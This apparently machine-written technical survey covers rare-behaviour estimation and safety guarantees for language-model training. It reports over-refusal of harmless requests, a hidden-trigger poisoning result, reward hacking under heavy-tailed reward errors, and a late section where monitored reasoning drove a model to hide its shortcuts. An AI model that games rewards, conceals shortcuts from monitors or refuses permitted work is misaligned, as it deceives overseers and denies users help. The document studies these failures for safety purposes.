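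In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) found that importance sampling over inputs often estimates a probability of zero for the rarest tokens because it finds no input that triggers them. Extrapolation tends to overestimate the probability. Their method splits a rare event into a series of more likely steps. For example, six steps that each succeed one time in ten give a probability of one in a million.

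The best method depends on whether underestimates or overestimates do more harm. One standard error score, for a true rate p and an estimate q, is p/q − ln(p/q) − 1. An estimate ten times too low scores 6.7, and one ten times too high scores 1.4. Extrapolation did better than Parulekar and Liu's method under this score, while theirs generally did better under scores that treat both errors alike. For a catastrophic failure, overestimating the rate is usually safer. Both studies used models of one to four layers and predicted single tokens, so the methods' accuracy may not carry over to long answers from large models.

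Developers also want to know what will happen when far more people use a model than tested it. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured the probability that each test query elicits a bad answer and extrapolated from the ten highest values. They assume that if P is the highest probability expected among n queries, −log P shrinks by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold.

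For example, suppose the highest probability is about one in a million (10⁻⁶) among 100 queries and one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) among 1,000. With ten times as many queries, the exponent shrinks from 6 to 4, or to two-thirds of its size. If it shrinks by the same ratio for each of the next two tenfold increases, it reaches 2.67 and then 1.78, so the worst of 100,000 queries should elicit the behaviour about 1.7% of the time.

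Jones and colleagues tested forecasts for instructions on making dangerous substances. Their forecasts for the worst query were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. When they used 900 queries to forecast the result for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. They tested increases of up to a thousandfold in the number of queries, and assumed that later queries would come from the same distribution as the test queries, which is not true when attackers adapt to the model.

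### Good behaviours lost by accident

In an early example, *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) tested four ways of making GPT-2 less toxic. One method raised the model's perplexity 2.1-fold on harmless tweets in mainstream American English but 4.3-fold on harmless tweets that mentioned minority groups. Before detoxification, perplexity on African-American English was about three times as high as on equivalent mainstream tweets. Another method, at its strongest setting, raised that ratio to almost 400.

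Xu and colleagues traced the problem to the training labels. Annotators unfamiliar with African-American English often mistake it for toxic language, and many toxic comments mention the minorities they attack. Detoxification therefore taught the model to avoid the dialect and the names of these groups. The activation maps described earlier are also trained on labelled toxic comments, so developers should test them for the same side effect.

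More recent work has focused on over-refusal, in which a model rejects harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", a question about stopping a computer program.

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) explains how training can make a model refuse harmless requests. A harmful training request may contain harmless phrases such as "Can you help me" or "create a video", and the model learns to refuse other requests that contain them. Developers usually add harmless requests with helpful answers to prevent this, but general examples may not resemble the harmful requests closely enough. Xue and colleagues instead rewrote the harmful requests to remove only the harmful intent, and trained the model to answer the rewritten versions.

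The table shows percentages for a version of Llama 3 that started with little tendency to refuse.

| Harmless examples used in training | Maths questions refused | Database requests refused | Harmless but suspicious-looking requests refused | Harmful requests not refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 0 | 0.8 | 16.8 | 85.7 |
| About 22,000 general examples | 95.8 | 99.1 | 99.9 | 1.4 |
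| 248 matched examples | 1.0 | 5.4 | 59.2 | 8.0 |

The matched examples restored almost all the maths answers, but the model still refused most of the suspicious-looking requests. They also made the model refuse fewer harmful requests. The researchers detected refusals by searching for typical phrases, so the last column includes any reply without such a phrase, even a useless one.

Refusals can also differ by language and by user. *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 refused 169 neutral prompts in English and none in Swahili. *TukaBench* (2026) found that models often refused close to half of a set of harmless prompts. Refusal rates did not clearly differ between English and African languages, but off-topic or incoherent answers were more common in the African languages, which a developer counting only refusals would have missed.

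In *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), models answered 706 prompts under some descriptions of the user and refused them under others. For instance, some models completed a sentence for a user described as white but refused to complete it for a user who stated a marginalized identity. The study tested finished models, so it does not show that alignment training caused the differences.

An overall improvement can also hide a widening relative gap between groups. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B refused 42% of prompts in African-American English and 39% of those in standard English. After training for fairness, the rates fell to 5.46% and 2.85%, but prompts in African-American English went from being 1.1 times as likely to be refused as those in standard English to 1.9 times as likely.

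### Behaviour behind a rare trigger

Some behaviours almost never appear in ordinary use but are common under a specific condition. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that harmful training data that has little effect on its own can create such a behaviour once developers add clean data. In a harmless demonstration, the trained model answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt contained a certain name, and never without it. In another experiment, misaligned answers rose from 6.7% to 15.7% under one system prompt but did not increase under an ordinary one.

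Suppose the name appears in one prompt in 10,000, and the model now answers 72% of those prompts in German, up from none. The share of German answers over all prompts rises by 0.72 in 10,000, so the total variation between the old and new pooled distributions is 0.000072 if nothing else changes. Averaging the total variation prompt by prompt gives the same number. A tester who draws prompts at random needs about 42,000 answers for a 95% chance of seeing at least one in German, while a tester who knows the name and puts it in every prompt needs three.

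Screening the harmful data alone may also miss the problem, because that data had little effect until the clean data was added. Developers therefore need to test the model trained on the final mixture.

### Protecting a rare behaviour

The most direct protection for a named behaviour is a **separate quota**, like the minimum and target shares in the earlier test procedure. The penalty from Dierking and colleagues, described earlier, pushes the model towards such targets during training. They show that as the ordinary KL penalty disappears, the share of each kind of answer approaches an exponential tilt of its target share:

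share ∝ target × exp(best reward / w),

where w is the weight of the quota penalty and "best reward" is the highest reward of any answer of that kind. If the hospital warning has a target of 2% and its best reward is 0.1 below that of ordinary advice, it keeps 0.75% at w = 0.1 but only 0.014% at w = 0.02. A weak quota therefore keeps the warning possible without keeping it at a useful frequency.

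Dierking and colleagues use one language model to decide which prompts the quota covers and another to classify several answers to each prompt. This adds computing time and a new source of error. If the classifier labels 2% of ordinary answers as warnings, a model that never gives a warning will appear to meet the 2% quota. They also pool the shares of warnings over many prompts, so a model could meet the quota by warning the wrong people.

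**Conditional tests** check that a model shows the behaviour to the people who need it. If 300 varied emergency prompts all produce a warning, the miss rate for such prompts is below about 1% with 95% confidence. If emergencies make up one in 1,000 ordinary prompts, a random test would need about 300,000 prompts to include 300 emergencies. The test set should also contain harmless prompts that look like emergencies, since a model that told every user to go to hospital would otherwise pass.

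Testing 20 behaviours in 10 languages, with 300 prompts for each combination, produces 60,000 answers that someone has to label. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) proposes setting acceptable failure rates by risk class, which would let developers spend most of this effort on critical decisions.

**Importance weights** let developers test rare prompts heavily and still estimate the overall failure rate. Suppose half the test prompts are emergencies, but only one in 1,000 real prompts is. Each emergency result then gets a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002 in the overall average, and each ordinary result gets 0.999/0.5 = 1.998. The developers need to know how common emergencies are in real use, because any error in that number carries over to the estimate.

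Training can instead give rare examples more weight. If 20 of 1,000 examples contain the warning and each counts 50 times, the warnings make up about half the total weight. But the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², falls from 1,000 to 77, so training becomes much noisier and the model may fit the quirks of those 20 examples. Weighting also cannot restore a behaviour missing from the data.

Finally, developers can give the transport method **a ground cost based on consequences**, like the penalty for changed doses described earlier. Suppose a behaviour appears once in 10,000 answers and rewording an answer costs 0.03. Replacing the behaviour must then cost more than 300 for its loss to outweigh rewording every answer. At a cost of 300, one mislabelled answer in a batch of 24 can add 12.5 to the average cost and dominate the training step. If the method allows deletion, the cap on costs can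 also cancel the protection.

These four measures protect only behaviours and conditions that someone has identified. To look for others, developers can run the old and new models on a large set of real prompts, rank the prompts by how much the answers changed, and read the answers that changed most. In a million prompts, 100 would contain the name from the German example, and about 72 of those would get an answer in German. Those answers would barely affect the average change, but they would probably rank near the top.

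## What a transport guarantee says about safety

Unlike quotas and targeted tests, a mathematical guarantee can cover every output, including ones nobody has thought of. But a theorem about distributions can be correct and still leave out the harm that matters most, so developers need to work out exactly what it covers.

### Four questions about a theorem

Suppose a team announces that training moved its model by a Wasserstein distance of at most 0.001. Four questions determine what that is worth.

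- **Which distributions?** The theorem may concern complete answers, next tokens, reward scores or internal activations. It may also describe the ideal solution of the training problem and not the model that training produced.
- **Which prompts?** A limit for every prompt is much stronger than a limit on the average, which can hide a reversed answer to a single prompt.
- **Which distance?** A small Wasserstein distance means little if the ground cost between a safe and a lethal answer is close to zero.
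- **Which events?** Some theorems limit the change in an average, while others limit the probability of every event. A limit of either kind may be too loose for rare events.

### Averages of smooth quantities

A small Wasserstein distance does guarantee something useful. Let f(x) be any score that an output can have, such as its reading difficulty, and suppose that the score never changes by more than L times the ground cost between two outputs. For any coupling π of old outputs x and new outputs y, the change in the average score is

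Σ π(x, y) ( f(y) − f(x) ) ≤ L Σ π(x, y) c(x, y).

For the optimal coupling, the sum on the right is the Wasserstein distance W, so the average can rise by at most L × W. Reversing the signs in the argument shows that it can also fall by at most L × W. If reading difficulty changes by at most 5 school grades per unit of ground cost, then at a distance of 0.001 the average difficulty can change by at most 0.005 grades.

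One distance therefore limits how much the average of any smooth quantity can change, including quantities that developers choose to measure later. Zhu and colleagues describe a similar use in reinforcement learning, where the Wasserstein error of an environment model limits the error in predicted rewards.

Harm often isn't smooth in this sense. In the earlier dosing example, the answers "5 mg" and "50 mg" had a ground cost of 0.03. If harm is 0 for the first and 1 for the second, L is at least 1/0.03, or about 33. The model that recommended 50 mg in 5% of its answers was at a Wasserstein distance of 0.0015 from the reference. With L equal to 1/0.03, the theorem's upper bound on the increase in harm is 5%, which is exactly the increase that occurred. A developer who assumed that L was 1 would have expected an increase of at most 0.15%.

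### From averages to events

Let A be a set of harmful outputs. The score that equals 1 inside A and 0 outside can jump between two very similar outputs, so the bound on averages may not apply to it. A bound on the probability of A needs a margin around the set.

Take the cheapest coupling, draw an old output X and a new output Y from it, and choose a margin δ. If Y is in A, there are two possibilities. Either the move from X to Y cost at most δ, so X was already within δ of a harmful output, or the move cost more than δ. The average cost of a move is W, so at most a share W/δ of moves can cost more than δ. This gives

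P_new(A) ≤ P_old(outputs within δ of A) + W/δ.

With W = 0.001 and δ = 0.1, the added term is 0.01. The bound can show that a harm remains below a few percent, but it allows a harm that used to occur once in a million answers to become ten thousand times as frequent, reaching 1%.

A model can nearly reach this bound, so a better proof would not make it much tighter. A model that turns 1% of its answers into harmful ones, moving each by just over 0.1, is only about 0.001 from the old model in Wasserstein distance. To reduce the added term to one in a million at the same δ, W would have to be 0.0000001.

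A larger δ shrinks the added term but makes more old outputs count as near misses. If the ground cost is 1 minus the cosine similarity of two embeddings, almost every old output counts as a near miss at δ = 1, and the added term is still 0.001. In the dosing example, even δ = 0.1 is too large, because every "5 mg" answer is within 0.1 of a "50 mg" answer, so the bound allows a probability of 1. With δ just below 0.03, the bound is about 5%, which is the true rate.

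A limit on the largest move is much stronger than a limit on the average move. If no output moves by more than δ, the added term disappears. When an editor rewrites finished answers, developers can enforce this limit by computing the ground cost of each edit and returning the original answer whenever the cost exceeds δ. An ordinary fine-tuned model doesn't produce its new answers from old ones, so there is no individual move to check.

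### KL limits and ratio limits

KL divergence covers every event too, but its limit on rare events is weak. Suppose an event has probability p under the reference model and q under the new one. Grouping all outputs into "event" and "no event" cannot increase the KL divergence, so

q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ KL(new‖reference).

With p at one in a million and a KL divergence of 1 nat (the unit for natural logarithms), q can be as high as 9.5%. A model reaches this limit by making every harmful answer about 95,000 times as likely and every other answer about 10% less likely. The divergence stays at 1 nat because KL averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, and the logarithm of 95,000 is only 11.5.

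Lowering the limit on KL divergence only slowly reduces the probability of harm that it allows. To keep that probability below 10 in a million, the KL divergence has to be below about 0.000014 nats. A limit of 13.8 nats or more allows the harmful event to become certain. In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) trained a small model with nine methods, which reached their best results at KL divergences of 27 to 45 from the initial model. Divergences this large cannot rule out that the models became dangerous, though this doesn't mean that they did.

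Averaging over prompts weakens the limit again. If one nat is the average, one prompt in 14 can have a divergence of 13.8 nats.

A bound on the probability ratio does control rare events. If no output is more than K times as likely under the new model as under the reference model, then adding up the outputs in A gives

P_new(A) ≤ K × P_reference(A).

The table compares four guarantees for a harm that occurs once in a million answers under the reference model. For the Wasserstein row, we assume that every harmless answer from the reference model is more than 0.1 away from any harmful one.

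| Guarantee | Highest probability of the harm |
|---|---|
| Probability ratio at most 10 | 0.001% |
| Total variation at most 0.001 | 0.1% |
| Wasserstein distance at most 0.001 | 1% |
| KL divergence at most 1 nat | 9.5% |

Some methods satisfy a ratio bound by construction. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers from the reference model and returns the one with the highest reward. It can return a harmful answer only if at least one of the n draws is harmful, which has a probability of at most n × p, where p is the probability that a single draw is harmful. With n = 10, a one-in-a-million harm stays below 10 in a million, even if the reward model scores the harmful answer highest. The KL divergence of this procedure from the reference model is at most ln 10 − 0.9, or 1.40 nats, but that bound alone would allow a harm rate as high as 13%.

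A ratio bound is harder to obtain for a fine-tuned model. Limiting each token's ratio is not enough, because the ratios multiply. If every token can become 1.1 times as likely, an answer of 100 tokens can become almost 14,000 times as likely. GRPO and related algorithms clip the probability ratio during training, but this only removes the incentive to push the ratio past the limit and does not stop it from going further. These algorithms also measure the ratio against the model at the start of the current round, so the ratio to the original model can keep growing.

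The exponential tilt multiplies the probability of each answer y by exp(R(y)/β)/Z, where Z is the reference model's average of exp(R/β). Z is at least the exponential of the reference model's average reward divided by β, so an exact tilt cannot make an answer more likely if it scores below that average reward. In the headache example, the average is 0.87 and the overdose advice scores 0, so its probability falls. But if the reward model wrongly gives some rare harmful answer a score of 1.5, a tilt with β = 0.1 makes that answer about 200 times as likely.

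### Estimating the distance from samples

These bounds all assume that developers know the distance. In practice, developers estimate it from samples, and estimating the Wasserstein distance takes many samples when outputs have many dimensions.

A sample represents a distribution well only if it has points near every region that holds probability. Halving the width of these regions in each of d dimensions multiplies their number by 2^d. When d is above 2, the typical error of a Wasserstein distance estimated from n outputs therefore shrinks like n^(−1/d). At d = 10, halving the error takes 1,024 times as much data. Ignoring constant factors, a million outputs give an error of about 0.25, and an error of 0.001 would take 10³⁰ outputs.

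Sentence embeddings have hundreds of dimensions or more. The outputs may vary along far fewer, and then the smaller number determines the error, but developers have to show that this is true of their own data.

An estimate computed from samples tends to overstate how much a model has changed. On average, the distance between two samples is at least as large as the distance between the distributions they come from, and even two samples from the same model are a positive distance apart. Overstating the change is the safer mistake, but it makes a very small distance impossible to demonstrate. A simple control is to split the reference model's answers into two halves and compute the distance between them. If a new model's distance from the reference is no larger than that, the comparison has detected no change, but a change smaller than the noise could still be present.

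Methods that compare single numbers avoid the problem. Melnyk and colleagues prove that the error of AOT, which sorts and matches scores, shrinks like n^(−1/2) with n samples, so four times the data halves it. Their proof uses the dual form of the transport problem, in which a price function replaces the coupling. In d dimensions, the logarithm of the number of price functions needed to approximate all the others to within ε grows like ε^(−d). Scores are single numbers, so d = 1, and this growth is slow enough to give the usual statistical rate of n^(−1/2).

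The theorem concerns the distributions of scores for preferred and rejected answers, on prompts from the population that the training data came from. It measures the distance between these distributions as the average penalty on quantile gaps. The theorem does not cover the probability of any particular kind of answer.

The theorem also requires that the scores and the penalty be bounded, that the scores not change too fast as the model's parameters change, and that training find the best parameters for the sample. Melnyk and colleagues point out that developers can satisfy the first condition by clamping scores to a fixed range. Nobody can verify that training has found the best parameters for a large neural network.

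Even then, the rate is more informative than the bound. One term in the proof grows with the square root of the ratio of adjustable parameters to examples. With 10 million parameters and 60,000 examples, that square root is about 13, so the bound is larger than the worst possible violation. The theorem explains why more data should help but doesn't certify a trained model.

Melnyk and colleagues write that their method "is not enough to address aspects related to the security and safety" of deploying a model, and that better benchmark results may not carry over to other tasks.

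### When the reward is wrong

Many guarantees concern the reward that training maximizes, which is only an estimate of what people want. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proves that the gain in average reward is at most proportional to the square root of the KL divergence from the reference model, provided that the reward has sub-Gaussian tails under that model, meaning that extreme scores are at least as rare as under a bell curve.

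The bound follows from an inequality that Wang and colleagues also use. For any quantity h and any λ > 0,

average of h under the new model ≤ (1/λ) [ KL(new‖reference) + log( average of exp(λh) under the reference ) ].

Let h be the reward minus its average under the reference model. If the tails are sub-Gaussian with scale σ, the logarithm is at most λ²σ²/2. Choosing the best λ then gives

gain in reward ≤ σ √(2 KL).

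With σ = 1, a KL divergence of 2 nats allows a gain of at most 2, and 8 nats allows at most 4. The gain equals the bound if the scores follow a bell curve that training shifts upward without changing its width.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) replaces the inequality with an equation for the best model under a KL penalty, which is the exponential tilt. Its gain in average reward equals β times the sum of the KL divergences in both directions. In the headache example at β = 1, the two divergences are 0.026 and 0.034, and the average reward rises by 0.060, from 0.870 to 0.930. The paper also shows how to compute the gain using only the reference model's samples and their scores, so developers can predict it before training.

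These results concern the measured reward. For safety, it is more useful to let h be the reward model's error, which is the measured reward minus the true reward. If the error has sub-Gaussian tails, its average can rise by at most σ√(2 KL), where σ is now the error's sub-Gaussian parameter, so a KL limit protects against a faulty reward model.

The protection fails if large errors are too common. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that when errors are heavy-tailed, some models reach an arbitrarily high reward under a KL limit without being more useful than the base model. They named the effect after Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimize for it.

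For example, a new model could behave like the reference model 99.9% of the time and give answers whose reward error exceeds some threshold t in the remaining 0.1%.

| Distribution of errors | Threshold t | KL divergence | Increase in average measured reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve with standard deviation 1 | 10 | 0.05 | about 0.01 |
| Error exceeds t with probability 1/t² | 1,000,000,000,000 | 0.05 | over 1,000,000,000 |

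Both models are equally close to the reference. With the bell curve, errors above 10 are so rare that shifting probability toward them uses up the KL budget for almost no gain. With the heavy tail, errors in the trillions are about as likely as errors above 10 are under the bell curve, so the model gains an enormous measured reward from answers that are no better.

Kwa and colleagues prove that when the reward's errors are light-tailed, relaxing the KL penalty lets the best model become arbitrarily useful. They also developed a way to measure the tails of reward models, and the models they examined were consistent with light tails. They caution that heavy tails are common in other fields, so rewards from new sources may have them. Capping the reward removes the extreme scores in the table, but training can still favor answers that wrongly score just below the cap.

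### Planning for a set of possible rewards

Wang and colleagues use transport to describe how wrong the reward might be. They consider every distribution of rewards within a Wasserstein distance δ of the learned reward model, a set called a Wasserstein ball. The ground cost between two lists of rewards for the same prompt is the sum of the absolute differences between the two rewards for each answer. Only average rewards affect the result, so for each prompt the ball reduces to all lists of rewards whose absolute differences from the learned list sum to at most δ.

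A cautious developer could choose the model whose worst average reward within the ball is highest. Wang and colleagues argue that this is too pessimistic. They minimize the worst regret, which is the gap between the chosen model's average reward and that of the best model someone could have chosen knowing the true reward. For answer probabilities π_i and learned rewards r_i, the worst regret has a closed form:

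δ + max over i of ( r_i − δ π_i ) − Σ π_i r_i.

In the worst case, the whole error δ falls on one high-scoring answer that the model gives too rarely. The best response is to spread probability over the high-scoring answers. The table applies both rules to the headache rewards of 1, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.

| Size of the ball | Rule | Painkiller | Water | Hospital | Overdose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Best worst-case reward | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 |
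| 1 | Smallest worst-case regret | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 3 | Best worst-case reward | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | Smallest worst-case regret | 0.35 | 0.317 | 0.317 | 0.017 |

A larger ball allows for more error in the reward model, but above a size of 2.8 both rules start to recommend overdoses, because with that much possible error the overdose advice could be good. The regret rule recommends them far less often. Neither rule uses the reference model's frequencies, so about three users in ten get the hospital warning.

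Wang and colleagues also prove that if the learned reward ranks all the answers correctly, the regret rule achieves at least as much true reward as the worst-case rule, even if the scores are inaccurate.

To train a language model, the method adds a bonus to the rewards in GRPO. The bonus is larger for high-scoring answers that the model rarely gives, and it grows as the model moves away from the initial one. Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, was trained on one reward model and evaluated with a second. The table shows each method's results at the point where its score from the second reward model peaked, averaged over five runs.

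| Method | Gain on the second reward model | Gain on the training reward | KL from the initial model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret rule | 1.43 | 2.53 | 32.5 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 | 38.8 |
| PPO, an older standard algorithm | 1.20 | 2.35 | 27.2 |
| Worst-case reward rule | 0.79 | 2.55 | 33.3 |

The regret rule had the best peak, while the worst-case rule did worse than ordinary training. But a simpler version of the regret rule, which gave the whole bonus to one answer in each group, reached only 1.17, so the gain depends on how developers implement the rule.

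Wang and colleagues evaluated the results with a second reward model, which they call "gold", rather than with human judges. They also used it to set the initial size of the ball and to tune other settings, so the training depended partly on the model used to evaluate it. Developers whose second reward model is poor would probably see less benefit.

The formal guarantee limits regret, but it holds only if the true reward lies inside the ball. The ball limits the total error over all answers, so a small error repeated across many wordings can put the true reward outside it. For example, if the reward model overrates each of 1,000 versions of the overdose advice by 0.1, the total error is 100.

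Another problem is that the guarantee is weakest for answers that are rare in the reward model's training data, which the reward model has learned least about. In a version of the guarantee that weights errors by how often answers appear in that data, the limit on regret grows with the change in an answer's probability divided by the answer's share of the data. Suppose two candidate models differ by 10 percentage points in how often they give an answer that made up one in a million training examples. The ratio is then 100,000, and an average reward error of 0.01 gives a regret limit of at least 2,000, which is meaningless for rewards between 0 and 1.

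The trained model also differs from the one in the theorems. It learns from small groups of sampled answers, using a smoothed maximum and rescaled probabilities, and it has to fit all prompts with one set of parameters.

### Better-looking distributions

A distribution can move towards its target while the behaviour it was supposed to represent gets worse. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which accompanies Dragan and Popa's (2026) overview of Google's safety work on one of its main models, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, includes an example from a small training run that was not part of any production model. Google analysed reward hacking in that run to estimate the effect of training that acts on a model's written reasoning. In reward hacking, a model takes shortcuts to earn a reward, such as exploiting a flaw in the grading.

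According to a passage from the report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to such shortcuts became 61% less frequent during training. Someone monitoring the reasoning would have seen a clear improvement. But features of the solutions associated with shortcuts became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled.

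In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning. This supports the explanation that pressure on the reasoning caused the model's silence about shortcuts in the other run.

A transport guarantee that covered only the reasoning text could not have revealed the problem. If the target distribution contained no mention of shortcuts, the model's reasoning moved closer to it, and a bound on the remaining distance would have been correct but falsely reassuring. A useful theorem would have to cover the joint distribution of reasoning and actions, with a ground cost that separates an honest solution from a shortcut the reasoning doesn't mention. Defining that cost would still require a way to recognize shortcuts.

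The same gap exists between training data and the model trained on it. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi et al., 2026) found that data that passed a safety screen could still make a small research model misaligned. A guarantee about the data, even one that covers every example, is therefore not a guarantee about the trained model. Developers would also need a theorem that limits how much a change in the data can alter the model's outputs, and none of the transport bounds above does this.

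### What guarantees are good for

Despite these gaps, a theorem can permanently rule out particular failures, which testing alone can't do. Best-of-four sampling cannot make any harm more than four times as common as under the reference model. Suppose 300,000 reference answers to a random sample of real prompts contain no instance of some harm. By the rule for clean samples, its rate is below one in 100,000 with 95% confidence, so the rate under best-of-four sampling is below four in 100,000. The developers don't need to repeat the large test when they change the reward model.

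A bound can also show before training that a plan will fail. In the brain-scan example, the minimum number of changed labels showed that no converter could both match a tumour-free target and keep the tumours.

Theorems also list their assumptions, and developers can check several of them:

- A single pair of similar outputs can refute an assumption about smoothness. Frias's reversed instruction about a study drug was at a ground cost of only 0.04 from the original, so if one version is harmless and the other has a harm score of 1, L is at least 25.
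- The tails of the reward are measurable, as Kwa and colleagues showed, although a finite sample cannot exclude a heavy tail beyond its largest value.
- Comparing the learned reward with expert ratings can show that the true reward lies outside the assumed ball.
- If monitoring finds clearly more than four harmful answers in 100,000 in the best-of-four example, something is wrong with the judge, the sample of prompts or the deployed software, or the original test was unlucky.

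Developers who update a model repeatedly also need to know how guarantees combine. If the ground cost is a distance, the Wasserstein distance from the original model is at most the sum of the distances between successive versions, so ten updates of 0.001 each stay within 0.01 of the original. Ratio bounds multiply, so ten updates that could each double an output's probability could together increase it 1,024 times. KL divergence has no comparable rule in general. A team that checks each update only against the previous version can therefore pass every check while a rare harm becomes common, so it should also compare each version with the original.
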